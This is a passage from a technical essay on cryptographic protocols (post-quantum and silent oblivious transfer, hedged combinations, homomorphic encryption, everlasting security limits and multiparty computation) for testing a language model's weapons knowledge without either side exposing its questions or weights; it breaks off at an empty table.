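The remaining question is key length. Doubling the offset from 128 to 256 bits raises the quantum search from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2¹²⁸. Büscher, Demmler and colleagues did this in *PQ MPC*, the code for their 2020 paper *Secure Two-Party Computation in a Quantum World*. They changed an existing library to use 256-bit wire keys and AES-256 in place of AES-128, and added a post-quantum OT.

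Longer keys add more overhead here than in ordinary encryption. A half-gates table grows from 32 to 64 bytes per AND gate, so the run of 2⁴⁰ gates that needed 35 terabytes now needs 70. The AES work grows to about 2.8 times as much, because AES produces 128 bits at a time, so each 256-bit key takes two calls, and AES-256 uses 14 rounds where AES-128 uses 10. In OT extension, the receiver prepares 256 pairs of strings instead of 128, which raises the traffic for a billion transfers from about 16 to 32 gigabytes.

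Because the quantum search is slow, 128 bits is probably enough for maths questions and for weights with a few years of commercial value. For weapons questions that must stay secret until 2054, doubling the traffic is a fairly small burden to take on as a precaution.

### OT from LPN

Designers often want less traffic and will accept one more assumption to get it. Silent OT, a method based on LPN, can make 8.4 million OTs (2²³) with less than a megabyte of messages, whereas the OT extension of Ishai and colleagues would send 134 megabytes.

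Each party begins with a list of 2²⁴ random 128-bit strings. The lists are identical except at 128 positions that only the receiver knows. At those positions, the receiver's string equals the sender's string ⊕ Δ, where Δ is the sender's secret offset.

The parties then compress their lists with the same public recipe, which makes each new entry the XOR of a fixed selection of old ones. If a selection includes an even number of the special positions, the offsets cancel and both parties get the same result. If the number is odd, their results differ by Δ. These are the same matched rows that OT extension produces, and the receiver's choice is whether the number is odd or even. The choices look random because of LPN, since each is the XOR of a public selection of bits from a list with very few ones.

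The starting lists take little traffic because the sender grows them from short seeds:

1. The parties divide the list into 128 blocks of 131,072 entries, with one special position in each.
2. For each block, the sender picks a seed and stretches it into two, then each of those into two, and so on for 17 rounds.
3. The receiver must learn every entry except the one at its special position. In each round, the sender offers the XOR of all the left-hand values or the XOR of all the right-hand values, and the receiver uses one OT to take the side away from its position. It knows the other values on that side, so it can work out the one that it lacked.
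4. The sender sends the XOR of all the final entries and Δ. The receiver removes the entries that it knows, and what remains is the missing entry ⊕ Δ.

This takes 128 × 17 = 2,176 small OTs, with about 70 kilobytes of messages. The parties can make these OTs by ordinary extension from post-quantum base OTs.

Prange's attack guesses half of the list and succeeds only if that half contains none of the 128 special positions, which happens about once in 2¹²⁸ tries. A quantum computer would need about 2⁶⁴ rounds. Using 256 special positions would raise that to about 2¹²⁸ and add about 60 kilobytes.

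In this construction, LPN protects only the receiver's choices. All 8.4 million choices depend on the 128 special positions, which amount to 2,176 bits of secret information. If the receiver later corrects its random choices to real ones, as described for preprocessed OT, the sender can record the corrections. If it could also guess a few thousand of the real choices and solve LPN, it would recover the positions and then every other choice. In a garbled circuit, these choices are the evaluator's input.

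Using LPN also adds an assumption to those the protocol already makes. If the base OT and LPN each had an independent 5 percent chance of failing over 25 years, the chance of at least one failing would be almost 10 percent. For long-lived secrets, a tester and a developer who have the bandwidth to send 134 megabytes per 8.4 million transfers should do so and avoid LPN.

The name of a library's extension method also doesn't indicate which base OTs the library uses. Version 0.1.0 of *CryProt-OT* (2025), research software by the programmer robinhundt, offers silent OT with protection against cheating participants, but its only base OT is Chou and Orlandi's. Computing a single discrete logarithm would therefore still expose the choices.

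### Mixing two key exchanges and two OTs

Hedging is simple for key exchange. The parties run ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve exchange side by side and hash the two shared secrets into one key. An attacker has to break both to get the key, and the combined exchange takes only 2,336 bytes. CIRG encourages such hybrids, provided that the schemes have different mathematical foundations, and advises users of ML-KEM to pick the highest security level their application can support. The tester and the developer can follow both recommendations when they encrypt the connection between them.

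OT is harder than key exchange to protect by combining two schemes, because it keeps a secret for each side. If we follow the approach used for key exchange, the sender splits each of its messages into two random-looking pieces whose XOR is the message, and sends one piece through scheme A and the other through scheme B. The receiver makes the same choice in both. To read the message it did not choose, the receiver needs both missing pieces, so the sender is safe if either scheme holds. But anyone who can break either scheme can learn the receiver's choice, so that choice is safe only if both hold.

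It is possible to turn this around by splitting the choice instead. The receiver picks two random bits whose XOR is its real choice and uses one in each scheme. The sender picks a random mask r and offers these pairs:

| Scheme | Offer for choice 0 | Offer for choice 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | r | r ⊕ m₀ ⊕ m₁ |
| B | r ⊕ m₀ | r ⊕ m₁ |

Suppose m₀ = 1, m₁ = 0 and r = 1. The sender then offers 1 and 0 in scheme A, and 0 and 1 in scheme B. A receiver that wants message 1 might use choice 1 in A and choice 0 in B. It gets 0 and 0, whose XOR is 0, the correct message. A sender that breaks one scheme learns only the receiver's choice in that scheme, which is a random bit. But a receiver that breaks A can XOR the two values offered there to get m₀ ⊕ m₁, then use the message it already has to work out the other.

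### Why two candidates are not enough

In 2005, Danny Harnik, Joe Kilian, Moni Naor, Omer Reingold and Alon Rosen proved that no general method can do better with two schemes if it uses them as black boxes and passes on every message they produce.

Suppose some method of combining two oblivious transfer (OT) protocols, A and B, protected both parties as long as either protocol was secure. The tester and the developer could then run it without cryptography. Whenever the method called for A, the developer would hand its input to the tester, who would compute A's output honestly and return it. Whenever it called for B, the tester would hand its input to the developer, who would do the same. The tester would see everything that passed through A, but B would be a perfect OT from its side because the developer handled it, so the method would have to keep the developer's secret safe. By the same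 reasoning, it would keep the tester's secret safe from the developer. The two would then have a secure OT that used only ordinary messages and relied on no hard problem. Such an OT cannot exist, so neither can the method.

Harnik and his co-authors also gave a method that works if any two of three schemes hold. It is possible to build one from the two tricks above:

1. For each of the pairs A and B, B and C, and A and C, split the choice. At most one scheme is broken, so every pair contains a sound one and hides the receiver's choice.
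2. Split each message into three pieces and send one piece through each pair. One of the pairs consists of two sound schemes, so the receiver cannot get the missing piece from it.

Each transfer uses each scheme twice. For 128 base OTs, that means 256 runs of each scheme, which is still cheap.

In 2007, Remo Meier, Bartosz Przydatek and Jürg Wullschleger gave a more precise condition by separately counting the schemes that protect each party. With n schemes, a combination can protect both parties if the number that protect the sender plus the number that protect the receiver is greater than n. One fully secure scheme out of two is not enough, since 1 + 1 is not greater than 2, but two out of three are enough, since 2 + 2 is greater than 3. If two schemes both hide the receiver's choice statistically, the receiver's count is always 2, so one scheme that protects the sender brings the total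 to 3, and simply splitting the messages is enough.

| Combination | Sender's messages are safe if | Receiver's choice is safe if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split the messages over two schemes | Either holds | Both hold |
| Split the choice over two schemes | Both hold | Either holds |
| Combine three schemes | Any two hold | Any two hold |
| Split the messages, with two schemes that hide the choice statistically | Either holds | Always |

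A combination of ML-KEM and Chou and Orlandi's elliptic-curve protocol falls between these cases. The curve protocol hides the receiver's choice perfectly, so the secrecy of that choice depends only on ML-KEM, while the sender's messages are safe if either scheme remains unbroken. OT extension reverses the sender and receiver roles in its base transfers, so in a garbled circuit the evaluator's input would be safe if either scheme remained unbroken, and the garbler's offset would be safe if ML-KEM did. This is more secure than ML-KEM alone and adds about 13 milliseconds. The curve may well be broken before long, though, so it is a weak second safeguard for anything that must stay secret past 2030.

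Code-based schemes are a better choice for the pairing. *A Framework for Efficient Adaptively Secure Composable Oblivious Transfer in the ROM* (2017) builds OT from LPN and from McEliece's 1978 encryption scheme, which relies on the difficulty of decoding a disguised error-correcting code. McEliece public keys are about a megabyte at high security levels, so 128 base OTs would take somewhat under 300 megabytes with Masny and Rindal's method.

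A third independent family is hard to find. ML-KEM and FrodoKEM aren't independent, because ML-KEM's equations are a special case of plain LWE's, so an algorithm that solved plain LWE at these sizes would break both. In a combination of lattices, codes and elliptic curves, a large quantum computer would break the curve scheme, and the lattice and code schemes would then both have to remain secure. A designer who can protect only one side with a two-scheme hedge should protect the party whose secret must last longer.

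### Homomorphic encryption without the ring

In homomorphic encryption, the secrecy of the tester's questions depends on LWE in every message, so a tester whose secrets must stay safe until 2039 would be wise to use plain LWE instead of the usual ring version.

The overhead of this replacement depends on how much of the computation happens under encryption. At ring degree 8,192 and a 218-bit modulus, a ring ciphertext takes 446 kilobytes and holds 8,192 numbers, or about 55 bytes per number. A plain LWE ciphertext with the same modulus and number of unknowns takes 223 kilobytes and holds one number.

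Reusing part of a ciphertext for several messages avoids most of this when the developer multiplies by known weights. In the toy scheme, the tester encrypted 5 under the key 1234 as (4321, 2616). It could reuse 4321 to encrypt a second message, 8, under a second key, 777. The last four digits of 4321 × 777 are 7417, and adding 800 and a noise of 3 gives 8220, so the ciphertext (4321, 2616, 8220) carries both messages. The developer multiplies each number by its weight, 7, and gets (247, 8312, 7540). To decrypt the second result, the tester computes 247 × 777, keeps the last four digits, 1919, and subtracts them from 7540. This gives 5621, which encodes 56 = 8 × 7 with noise 21.

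With 8,192 messages per ciphertext, the plain LWE ciphertext is exactly as large as the ring LWE one. For each weight, the developer does about twice as many operations as in the unencrypted model, on much longer numbers, and this overhead shrinks as the tester packs more messages together. Every message in a ciphertext is multiplied by the same weight, so the tester has to process thousands of tokens in parallel. It can do this when it scores fixed answers to a large test suite. The method does not help with a single long conversation, or with the steps where a language model multiplies two hidden numbers.

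Protecting the weights permanently takes much more computation in the plain scheme, however. The developer hides the first part of each reply by adding a random selection of encryptions of zero. For a statistical guarantee, the selection must contain at least as many random bits as that part of the reply, which is 8,192 × 218, or about 1.8 million. In a ring scheme, the developer can multiply each encryption of zero by a random list of 8,192 small numbers, so a few hundred encryptions are enough. In the plain scheme, a yes-or-no choice adds only one random bit per encryption, so the developer would need about 1.8 million encryptions and would have to add up about half of them for every reply. Choosing random multipliers from a wider range reduces the number of encryptions needed but increases the noise. A developer whose weights need protection for only a few years can instead use a fresh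 encryption of zero, which looks random as long as plain LWE holds and takes far less computation.

Fully homomorphic encryption, in which the developer also computes the nonlinear steps without the tester's help, loses much more efficiency on plain LWE. GSW, a scheme by Gentry, Sahai and Waters that can run on plain LWE, represents each encrypted bit as a large grid of numbers. With 1,024 unknowns and a 27-bit modulus, which the 2018 standard allows at that size, one encrypted bit takes about 96 megabytes, too much for running a language model. Two-party protocols avoid this problem by handling the nonlinear steps with OT, and they can hedge in the OT instead.

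A tester could also hedge the linear steps by splitting each question into two random-looking numbers and encrypting them under two different schemes. The developer would apply its weights to both, and the tester would add the results. Combining ring-LWE with plain LWE would be no more secure than using plain LWE alone, for the same reason as with the two key-encapsulation schemes. *A Survey on Quantum-Safe Cryptographic Mechanisms* mentions code-based homomorphic encryption as an alternative, which would add a separate hardness assumption but is much less mature.

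### Buterin's call for a backup

Vitalik Buterin thinks this dependence on lattices is the main lesson of the November papers. According to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026), he wrote on 1 December that developers "desperately need" other foundations, if only as a backup, for programmable cryptography, by which he means tools that compute on hidden data. CryptoPotato reports that he called the new attack "for now galactic, but nevertheless serious".

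His proposed replacement is obfuscation, which turns a program into a form that anyone can run but nobody can understand. It would hide the program's logic gates inside an object of about a gigabyte, and hide many computations together so that they conceal one another. He named two existing approaches, local mixing and tensor-product obfuscation. He considers large programs acceptable because the inputs and outputs stay small and computers keep getting faster. He described these predictions as "non-consensus" in the title of his post on ethresear.ch, a forum for Ethereum researchers.

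Others drew different conclusions from the same papers. Justin Drake, another Ethereum researcher, said they vindicated Bitcoin's and Ethereum's plans to rely on hash functions alone, and invited other blockchains to skip lattice-based signatures. Mert Mumtaz, who runs the software company Helius, dismissed the release as a "nothingburger". Relying on hash functions alone works for signatures but not for secure computation. Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed in 1989 that a hash function used as a black box is not enough for two strangers to agree on a key. Since two parties who have OT can agree on a key, such a hash function is not enough for OT either. A tester and a developer therefore need some public-key assumption, and if lattices failed, they would have to fall back on codes, which require larger messages.

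In *Obfuscation (Part II)* (July 2026), Buterin described a faster obfuscation method called diamond iO as "still infeasible today", perhaps a few optimizations away from its first uses. Diamond iO also depends on untested assumptions about noisy equations, so it would not be a backup for lattices. Obfuscation would also help a recorder, because if the developer sent the tester an obfuscated model, the tester would have the weights in a single file that it could keep and attack indefinitely.

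## Choosing the one side that can be protected forever

Protocols based on post-quantum assumptions should keep a recording unreadable for longer, but a secret that must last until 2104 needs protection that no later discovery can break. When two parties exchange ordinary messages, a protocol can give that protection to either party but not both.

### The proof for one AND gate

A method that protected both parties forever in every computation would also protect them when they compute a single AND, so it is enough to prove that no method can protect both forever for AND. The lecture slides of MIT's *Foundations of Cryptography* contain a short proof, due to Rotem Oshman.

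Suppose the developer holds a bit x, the tester holds a bit y, and both should learn x AND y. A party whose bit is 0 already knows the answer is 0, so it must learn nothing about the other bit from the run.

1. Each message depends only on its sender's input and random choices and on the earlier messages. The probability of a transcript t is therefore a product with one factor per message. Putting the developer's factors into α and the tester's into β gives P(t | x, y) = α_x(t) · β_y(t).
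2. A tester with the bit 0 must see the same distribution whichever bit the developer holds, so α₀(t) · β₀(t) = α₁(t) · β₀(t). For a developer with the bit 0, the same reasoning gives α₀(t) · β₀(t) = α₀(t) · β₁(t).
3. Take any transcript that can occur when both bits are 0. Neither α₀(t) nor β₀(t) is zero, so we can cancel them and get α₁(t) = α₀(t) and β₁(t) = β₀(t). The transcript is then exactly as likely when both bits are 1.
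4. For the inputs (0, 0), the probabilities of these transcripts add up to 1. They also add up to 1 for (1, 1), so no other transcript can occur there.

All four pairs of inputs therefore produce the same distribution of transcripts. A developer that holds 1 sees the same distribution whether the tester's bit is 0 or 1, so it cannot work out the answer.

The obvious protocol fails at step 2. If the tester announces its bit and the developer replies with the answer, a developer that holds 0 learns the tester's bit.

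MIT leaves the statistical version, which allows a small error, as an exercise. P(t | 0, 0) · P(t | 1, 1) equals P(t | 0, 1) · P(t | 1, 0), since both factor into α₀β₀α₁β₁. We can measure the overlap between two distributions by multiplying the probabilities they give each transcript t, taking the square root, and summing over all t. By this measure, the distributions for (0, 0) and (1, 1) overlap exactly as much as those for (0, 1) and (1, 0). So if privacy holds up to a statistical distance δ, the distributions for (0, 0) and (1, 1) are at most 2√δ apart. With δ = 2⁻⁴⁰, that is 2⁻¹⁹, or about one in 500,000, so the transcript contains almost no information about the answer.

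Extra parties, or matched random numbers dealt in advance, get around the proof because the probability no longer splits into one factor per side.

### An attacker that waits

Everlasting security limits the attacker's computing power only while the protocol runs. This does not help against a party that follows the protocol and keeps its records, because that party does no hard computation during the run and the limit therefore has no effect on its view. Afterward, the view must hide the other party's bit from unlimited computing power, the same condition as in step 2 of the proof.

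In a protocol with computational security, the distributions for different inputs really do differ, although nobody can detect the difference yet.

### Which computations can protect both parties

Some computations avoid the problem. In 2009, Künzler, Müller-Quade and Raub, in *Secure Computability of Functions in the IT setting with Dishonest Majority*, worked out which functions allow what they call long-term security, their name for everlasting security. For two parties, the test works on the table of outputs:

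1. Strike out any input that a party has no reason to use, because another input looks the same to the other party and teaches its user at least as much.
2. Look for a party that can announce which of two groups its input belongs to, without telling the other party anything that the output would not have told it anyway.
3. Cut the table down to that group and repeat, until each party can work out its output alone.

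XOR passes, since anyone who knows the result and one of the bits can calculate the other bit, so the two parties can tell each other their bits. A Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody buys, also passes. AND fails at step 2, because a party that holds 0 would learn something the output does not reveal. Yao's millionaires' problem fails too. If each fortune is 0 or 1, the first millionaire is richer only when the first fortune is 1 and the second is 0, which is an AND with one bit flipped.

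Limiting the attacker's computing power during the run adds some functions to the list. XOR, for example, is secure for long-term purposes, but an attacker with unlimited power from the start could cheat. Even with the limit, XOR cannot be fair, since whoever learns the other's bit first can stop. Künzler and colleagues also proved that if the attacker is unlimited from the start, quantum messages do not let two parties securely compute any function outside the long-term list. In 2009 nobody knew whether, against such an attacker, quantum messages allow any function that ordinary messages do not.

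A model test belongs with AND. Imagine two models and two test suites, with a pass or fail that both sides learn:

| | Suite 1 | Suite 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak model | Fail | Fail |
| Strong model | Fail | Pass |

Any useful test has a corner like this in its table. Kraschewski and Müller-Quade call it an OT-core in *Completeness Theorems with Constructive Proofs for Finite Deterministic 2-Party Functions*, and prove that two parties who could compute such a table securely could use it to build OT. If a model could be tested with lasting security for both sides, any function could therefore be computed with the same security, which is impossible.

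Giving the score only to the tester does not help. In *The all-or-nothing nature of two-party secure computation*, Beimel, Malkin and Micali (1999) showed that anyone who can securely compute one non-trivial function with output to one party can securely compute all such functions. By Joe Kilian's criterion, as restated by Kraschewski and Müller-Quade, the function is trivial exactly when a single test suite would reveal at least as much about every model as any other suite. The tester would then have no reason to hide its choice.

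A model test with public questions does pass, because the tester has no secret. The developer can run the questions itself and announce the score, but the tester then needs some reason to believe it.

### Secrecy without assumptions, honesty with them

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The developer commits to its weights and cannot change them later, and the tester cannot see them. Barak and colleagues point out that if nobody can ever change a commitment, its contents are hidden only from attackers with limited computing power. A designer who wants the contents to stay secret forever has to accept that an attacker with unlimited computing power could change them.

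Torben Pedersen's 1991 scheme makes that trade. To commit to a value m, the sender picks a random r and publishes gᵐ·hʳ, where g and h are public numbers. With g = 2, h = 8 and remainders taken after division by 23, a commitment to 5 with r = 4 is 9 × 2 = 18. But m = 1 with r = 9 also gives 2 × 9 = 18, and every other m from 0 to 10 has an r that gives 18 too. Someone who examines the recording in 2050, even with unlimited computing power, cannot tell from 18 which of these values was committed.

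To cheat, the developer must know that 8 is 2³, which would let them open 18 as either 5 or 1. The assumption therefore has to hold only until the tester accepts the result, which may take only days. Since 256-bit curves may already be broken, a designer today should use a hiding commitment that does not need them. The construction that Künzler and colleagues cite needs only a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. But if two states plan to check the same commitment for ten years, the assumption must hold that long.

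A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. In a classic example, which works for any claim whose proof a computer can check quickly, the prover knows how to color the points of a network with three colors so that no line joins two points of the same color:

1. The prover shuffles the three colors at random and commits to the color of every point.
2. The verifier picks one line.
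3. The prover opens the two envelopes at its ends, and the verifier checks that the colors differ.

If the network has a thousand lines, the verifier catches a prover without a valid coloring with probability at least 1/1000 in each round, so the prover's chance of escaping is below 2⁻⁴⁰ after about 28,000 rounds. The verifier sees only two different random colors per round, plus many unopened commitments. If the commitments hide their contents statistically, the recording will never reveal the coloring. Cryptographers call this version a statistical zero-knowledge argument, where "argument" means that a prover with unlimited computing power during the run could cheat.

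Commitments and arguments of this kind can force both parties to follow a protocol while it runs, without giving someone who records the messages anything to attack later. This is why, as Künzler and colleagues showed, the functions that can be computed with long-term security are exactly those that two parties could compute securely against an attacker who has unlimited computing power but sends only the messages the protocol prescribes.

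With public questions, the developer commits to its weights before the tester publishes the questions, so that it cannot train on them. The developer then runs the model and proves that the score is right. The weights stay secret forever, apart from what the score reveals. The tester has to write new questions for every test, which is acceptable for school mathematics but not for questions about weapons. Proving that an entire language model ran correctly is also far slower than running it.

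### Protecting one party forever

When both sides have secrets, only one side's can be protected forever. Chou and Orlandi's OT perfectly hides the receiver's choice. Brakerski and Döttling's *Two-Message Statistically Sender-Private OT from LWE* protects the sender instead. The sender's messages are statistically secure even against a cheating receiver, while the privacy of the receiver's choice depends on LWE. Earlier protocols of this kind relied on number-theoretic problems that quantum computers can attack.

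*Simpler Statistically Sender Private Oblivious Transfer from Ideals of Cyclotomic Integers*, by Micciancio and Sorrell, greatly reduces the traffic by using ring-LWE. Bitansky and Freizeit's *Statistically Sender-Private OT from LPN and Derandomization* (2022) replaces LWE with LPN and a standard complexity-theoretic assumption. *A Framework for Statistically Sender Private OT with Optimal Rate* (2023) reduces the traffic to about two bits per transfer for very large batches, but it relies partly on a Diffie-Hellman assumption, so a quantum computer would expose the receiver's choices.

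A designer can also turn an OT around. Suppose the parties have an OT in which the tester is the sender, but they need one in which the developer sends b₀ or b₁ and the tester chooses with the bit c. Wolf and Wullschleger, in *Oblivious Transfer is Symmetric*, do this with a single OT and one extra bit:

1. The tester picks a random bit r and offers r and r ⊕ c.
2. The developer uses b₀ ⊕ b₁ as its choice and receives a bit a.
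3. The developer sends b₀ ⊕ a.
4. The tester XORs that bit with r and gets the message it wanted.

For example, if b₀ = 1, b₁ = 0, c = 1 and r = 1, the tester offers 1 and 0. The developer's choice is 1, so it receives 0 and sends 1 ⊕ 0 = 1. The tester computes 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, which is b₁. The parties swap roles but each keeps the security it had before, so an OT that protects its sender forever becomes one that protects its receiver forever. Each reversal handles a single bit, so a 128-bit wire key takes 128 reversed transfers.

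As described earlier, the evaluator of a garbled circuit can keep its input safe forever if the parties skip OT extension and use an OT that hides the receiver's choices statistically. Khurana and Mughees (2020) turned this observation into a protocol that also resists cheating, which Badrinarayanan, Patranabis and Sarkar, in *Statistical Security in Two-Party Computation Revisited*, describe and extend. If the tester's questions get the lasting protection, it works as follows:

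1. The developer sends the first message of the OTs.
2. The tester sends its choices, one for each bit of its questions, hidden statistically.
3. The developer completes the OTs and sends a garbled circuit, whose output is the score encrypted under the developer's own key.
4. The tester evaluates the circuit and returns the encrypted score.
5. The developer decrypts the score and sends it to the tester.

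Any protocol of this strength needs at least four rounds if one party learns the result, and five if both do. The encryption in round 3 is needed for the security proof. The simulator learns a cheating tester's input only in round 4, too late to build a circuit with the right answer, so it sends a circuit that outputs an encrypted zero.

To prevent cheating, the tester proves with statistical zero-knowledge arguments that its messages are correct. The developer can use an ordinary zero-knowledge proof, because its secret has only computational protection anyway. That proof finishes in round 5, after the tester answers in round 4, so the tester locks its answer. The developer can open the lock only if it has evidence that it generated its earlier messages honestly. Otherwise the answer stays statistically hidden.

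One drawback is that the developer learns the score first and could stop the protocol if the score were embarrassing. The tester can prevent this by adding a random mask to its input and having the circuit output the masked score. The developer then passes on to the tester a number that it cannot interpret.

Khurana and Mughees based their protocol on LWE or on one of two number-theoretic assumptions, and Badrinarayanan and colleagues added several more. Both constructions aim for few rounds and weak assumptions rather than speed. Badrinarayanan and colleagues report no implementation, and nobody appears to have published a complete one.

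### Lasting protection for a language model test

Garbling a whole language model would be impractical, with or without lasting protection. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes around 250 AND gates, so the 700 billion multiplications needed to run Llama2-7B on one test item would require about 5.6 petabytes of garbled tables. Rajore and colleagues measured 38.6 gigabytes per item with a mixed protocol.

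In the multiplications of a mixed protocol, the party that computes on the other's encrypted data can have lasting protection if it adds the flooding noise and statistically random encryptions of zero described earlier. Hwang (2025) points out in *Practical TFHE Ciphertext Sanitization for Oblivious Circuit Evaluation* that encryption alone does not provide this protection. If the developer computes everything under fully homomorphic encryption, it needs to clean only the final result, which takes about a second per ciphertext with published software, but the rest of the computation is extremely slow.

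The nonlinear steps need OTs that permanently protect the same party. Llama2-7B applies its activation function about 350,000 times per token, or 35 million times for an item of 100 tokens. If the protected party evaluates a small garbled circuit each time and inputs a 32-bit share, each item needs 1.1 billion OTs. At 10,000 OTs per second per core, this would take 31 hours on one core, or about two minutes on a thousand cores. The whole test of 5,153 items would take a thousand cores about a week. With Chou and Orlandi's protocol, the OT messages alone would add about 72 gigabytes per item, nearly twice the traffic of the existing system.

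These figures leave out the garbled tables and the model's other nonlinear steps, so the real total would be several times higher, though a state could still afford it. But with Chou and Orlandi's protocol, the other party's secret would depend on elliptic curves, and OTs based on LWE would need more traffic.

The protected party can also be the garbler if it uses information-theoretic garbling, which replaces the cipher with one-time masks. An ordinary garbled circuit uses a cipher to stretch each short key into as many masks as needed. Without a cipher, every mask uses up fresh key bits. In the simplest version, each input key has to mask two rows of the gate's table, so keys double in length with each layer back from the output. The first keys are about a million times longer than the last in a circuit with twenty layers, and about 10³⁰ times longer with a hundred.

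Badrinarayanan and colleagues note that such garbling is known only for shallow circuits, whose depth grows logarithmically with the input length. A language model's circuit is hundreds of gates deep, but a single activation step can be shallow. The parties hold shares between steps, so they could garble each step separately and use an OT that protects the sender statistically. Khurana and Mughees used this kind of garbling for the lock in round 4 because the circuit that checks the evidence is shallow.

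| Method | Safe forever | Other party's secret depends on | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary garbling, receiver-private OT | Evaluator's input | OT assumption, 128-bit search | One public-key OT per input bit |
| Information-theoretic garbling, sender-private OT | Garbler's input | OT assumption | Shallow circuits only |
| Homomorphic encryption with flooding | Data of the party that computes | LWE or ring-LWE | Nonlinear steps need OT or very slow computation |

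### Questions or weights

The case for protecting the questions is strongest when they concern weapons and the model is commercial. The questions may have to stay secret for 25 or 75 years, while the weights lose most of their commercial value in about three years. A tester may also use the same questions on several countries' models, so one developer that decrypted them could spoil the test for everyone.

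A developer can reply that the tester can leave out its most revealing questions, or ask about a harmless organism that poses the same technical problem. The developer cannot remove anything from the weights without changing the model being tested. If the state trained the model on its own weapons data, the weights may contain more dangerous knowledge than the questions do, and anyone who recovers the weights can run the model and ask it anything.

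The number of runs also favors giving the developer lasting protection. A sensitive question needs it only in the runs that include that question, so the tester could keep weapons questions to a few runs. Every run uses the weights, however, and if even one protects them only with LWE, an attacker who breaks LWE can get them from that run. Alternating between the two kinds of protection therefore doesn't give the weights lasting protection unless the developer changes models in between.

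When a tester asks a commercial model about weapons, the questions should probably get the lasting protection. For a state's weapons model, the weights should get it, and the tester should choose questions whose later exposure would do little harm. Rivals may disagree about which case applies. A developer may not admit that its model contains weapons knowledge, and a tester that insists on 75 years of secrecy reveals something about its questions. If each state tests the other's model, a rule such as "questions always get the protection" applies equally to both, but the state with the better models has more to lose.

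The parties may also disagree about how risky computational protection is. A state that has secretly found an attack on lattices would want its rival's secret to depend on LWE and the lasting protection to go to its own. The rival cannot tell this apart from ordinary caution, so it should accept computational protection only for a secret whose exposure it could tolerate.

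## Removing the assumption with more parties or pre-dealt randomness

The proof that no two-party protocol can protect both secrets forever applies only when the parties start without matched random numbers. If a third party joins the computation, or hands out matched random numbers before it starts, the tester and the developer can both have statistical security. They must then trust the third party for as long as the secrets matter.

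### Computing on shares

In 1988, Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson, and independently David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård, showed that several parties can securely compute any function together without relying on a hard problem. Such protocols need private channels between the parties and an honest majority, meaning that more than half of the parties do not pool their information.

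These protocols use a form of secret sharing that Adi Shamir published in 1979. The owner of a secret number picks a line with a random slope whose height at zero is that number, then gives each party the line's height at a different nonzero point. Any two heights determine the line and therefore the secret, but one height alone is equally consistent with every possible secret.

Suppose the tester holds 4, the developer holds 7, and a neutral laboratory acts as the third party. All arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 11. The tester picks slope 3 and the developer picks slope 5.

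| | Tester (point 1) | Developer (point 2) | Laboratory (point 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of 4, from 4 + 3z | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| Share of 7, from 7 + 5z | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Sum of own two shares | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Product of own two shares | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| New share of the product | 1 | 7 | 2 |

Addition needs no messages, because the sum of two lines is a line. Any two parties can recover the result. For example, the heights at points 1 and 2 are 8 and 5, so the result is 2 × 8 − 5 = 11, which is 0 modulo 11, the same as 4 + 7.

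The product of two lines is a parabola, and it takes three heights to fix one. The height at zero is three times the first, minus three times the second, plus the third: 21 − 15 + 0 = 6, which is what 4 × 7 = 28 leaves. The parties should not simply publish their products, because this parabola is not random enough to hide the inputs. They share the products again instead, in a simplified procedure from 1998:

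1. Each party draws a new line through its own product and sends out the heights. The tester shares 7 with slope 2 and gets the heights 9, 0 and 2. The developer shares 5 with slope 4 and gets 9, 2 and 6. The laboratory shares 0 with slope 1 and gets 1, 2 and 3.
2. Each party combines the three heights at its own point, using the same factors 3, −3 and 1. The tester gets 27 − 27 + 1 = 1, the developer gets 0 − 6 + 2, which leaves 7, and the laboratory gets 6 − 18 + 3, which leaves 2.
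3. The new shares 1, 7 and 2 lie on a line whose height at zero is 6, so the parties can go on to the next step of the computation.

The tester's record contains one share of the developer's weight of 7, and that share is 1. A weight of 0 with slope 1 would give the same share, as would a weight of 2 with slope 10, so no amount of computing power can determine the weight from that share alone.

With more parties, the owner can use a curve of higher degree t, so that any t + 1 parties can recover the secret but t parties together learn nothing about it. A product then lies on a curve of degree 2t, so recovering it takes 2t + 1 parties. If some parties may also send false numbers, perfect security requires 3t + 1. Tal Rabin and Ben-Or showed in 1989 that 2t + 1 are enough even then, if the parties have a broadcast channel and accept a tiny chance of error.

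| Parties | How many can pool their records and learn nothing | How many can also cheat, with perfect security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |

### Published speeds for language models

Fast three-party systems usually replace Shamir's lines with a simpler scheme, in which the owner splits a number into three random pieces and gives each party two of them. Cheng, Xia and colleagues write out the multiplication in *Mosformer*. Suppose that, modulo 11, 4 splits into 2, 5 and 8, and 7 splits into 1, 9 and 8. The product of the two sums has nine terms, and for each term some party holds both factors. The first party can compute 2 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 9, which leaves 3. The second and third parties get 3 and 0 in the same way, and the total is 6, which is 4 × 7 modulo 11.

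Each party then adds a mask and sends the result to a neighbor, so that everyone holds two pieces again. The three masks add up to zero, so they don't change the total. To add up 4,096 products in a model, each party does its adding first and sends only one number, so the matrix multiplications take little traffic.

In *Puma*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran LLaMA-7B among three servers in under five minutes per generated token. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), an overview of ways to give customers assurance about hosted models, this was the first such run of a model that large, and most tests of cryptographic inference still use models no larger than BERT, which is far smaller. With a prompt of eight tokens, Puma took 200 seconds and about 1.8 gigabytes of traffic, and each further token added around 20 seconds and 0.2 gigabytes. At that rate, a 100-token item would take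 33 minutes and 22 gigabytes. The 5,153 items that Rajore and colleagues used would take one trio of servers four months, or ten trios twelve days.

Systems with two servers and a dealer are much faster because the dealer does much of the work beforehand and the servers use GPUs. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) ran LLaMA-3.1-8B on 64 tokens in 10.6 seconds, but the run used 160 gigabytes of dealt material. For 5,153 items of that length, the dealer would need to deliver about 820 terabytes. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) found that making and delivering this material dominates the total cost, and that papers that report only online time omit it.

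| System | Who computes | Test | Time | Data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
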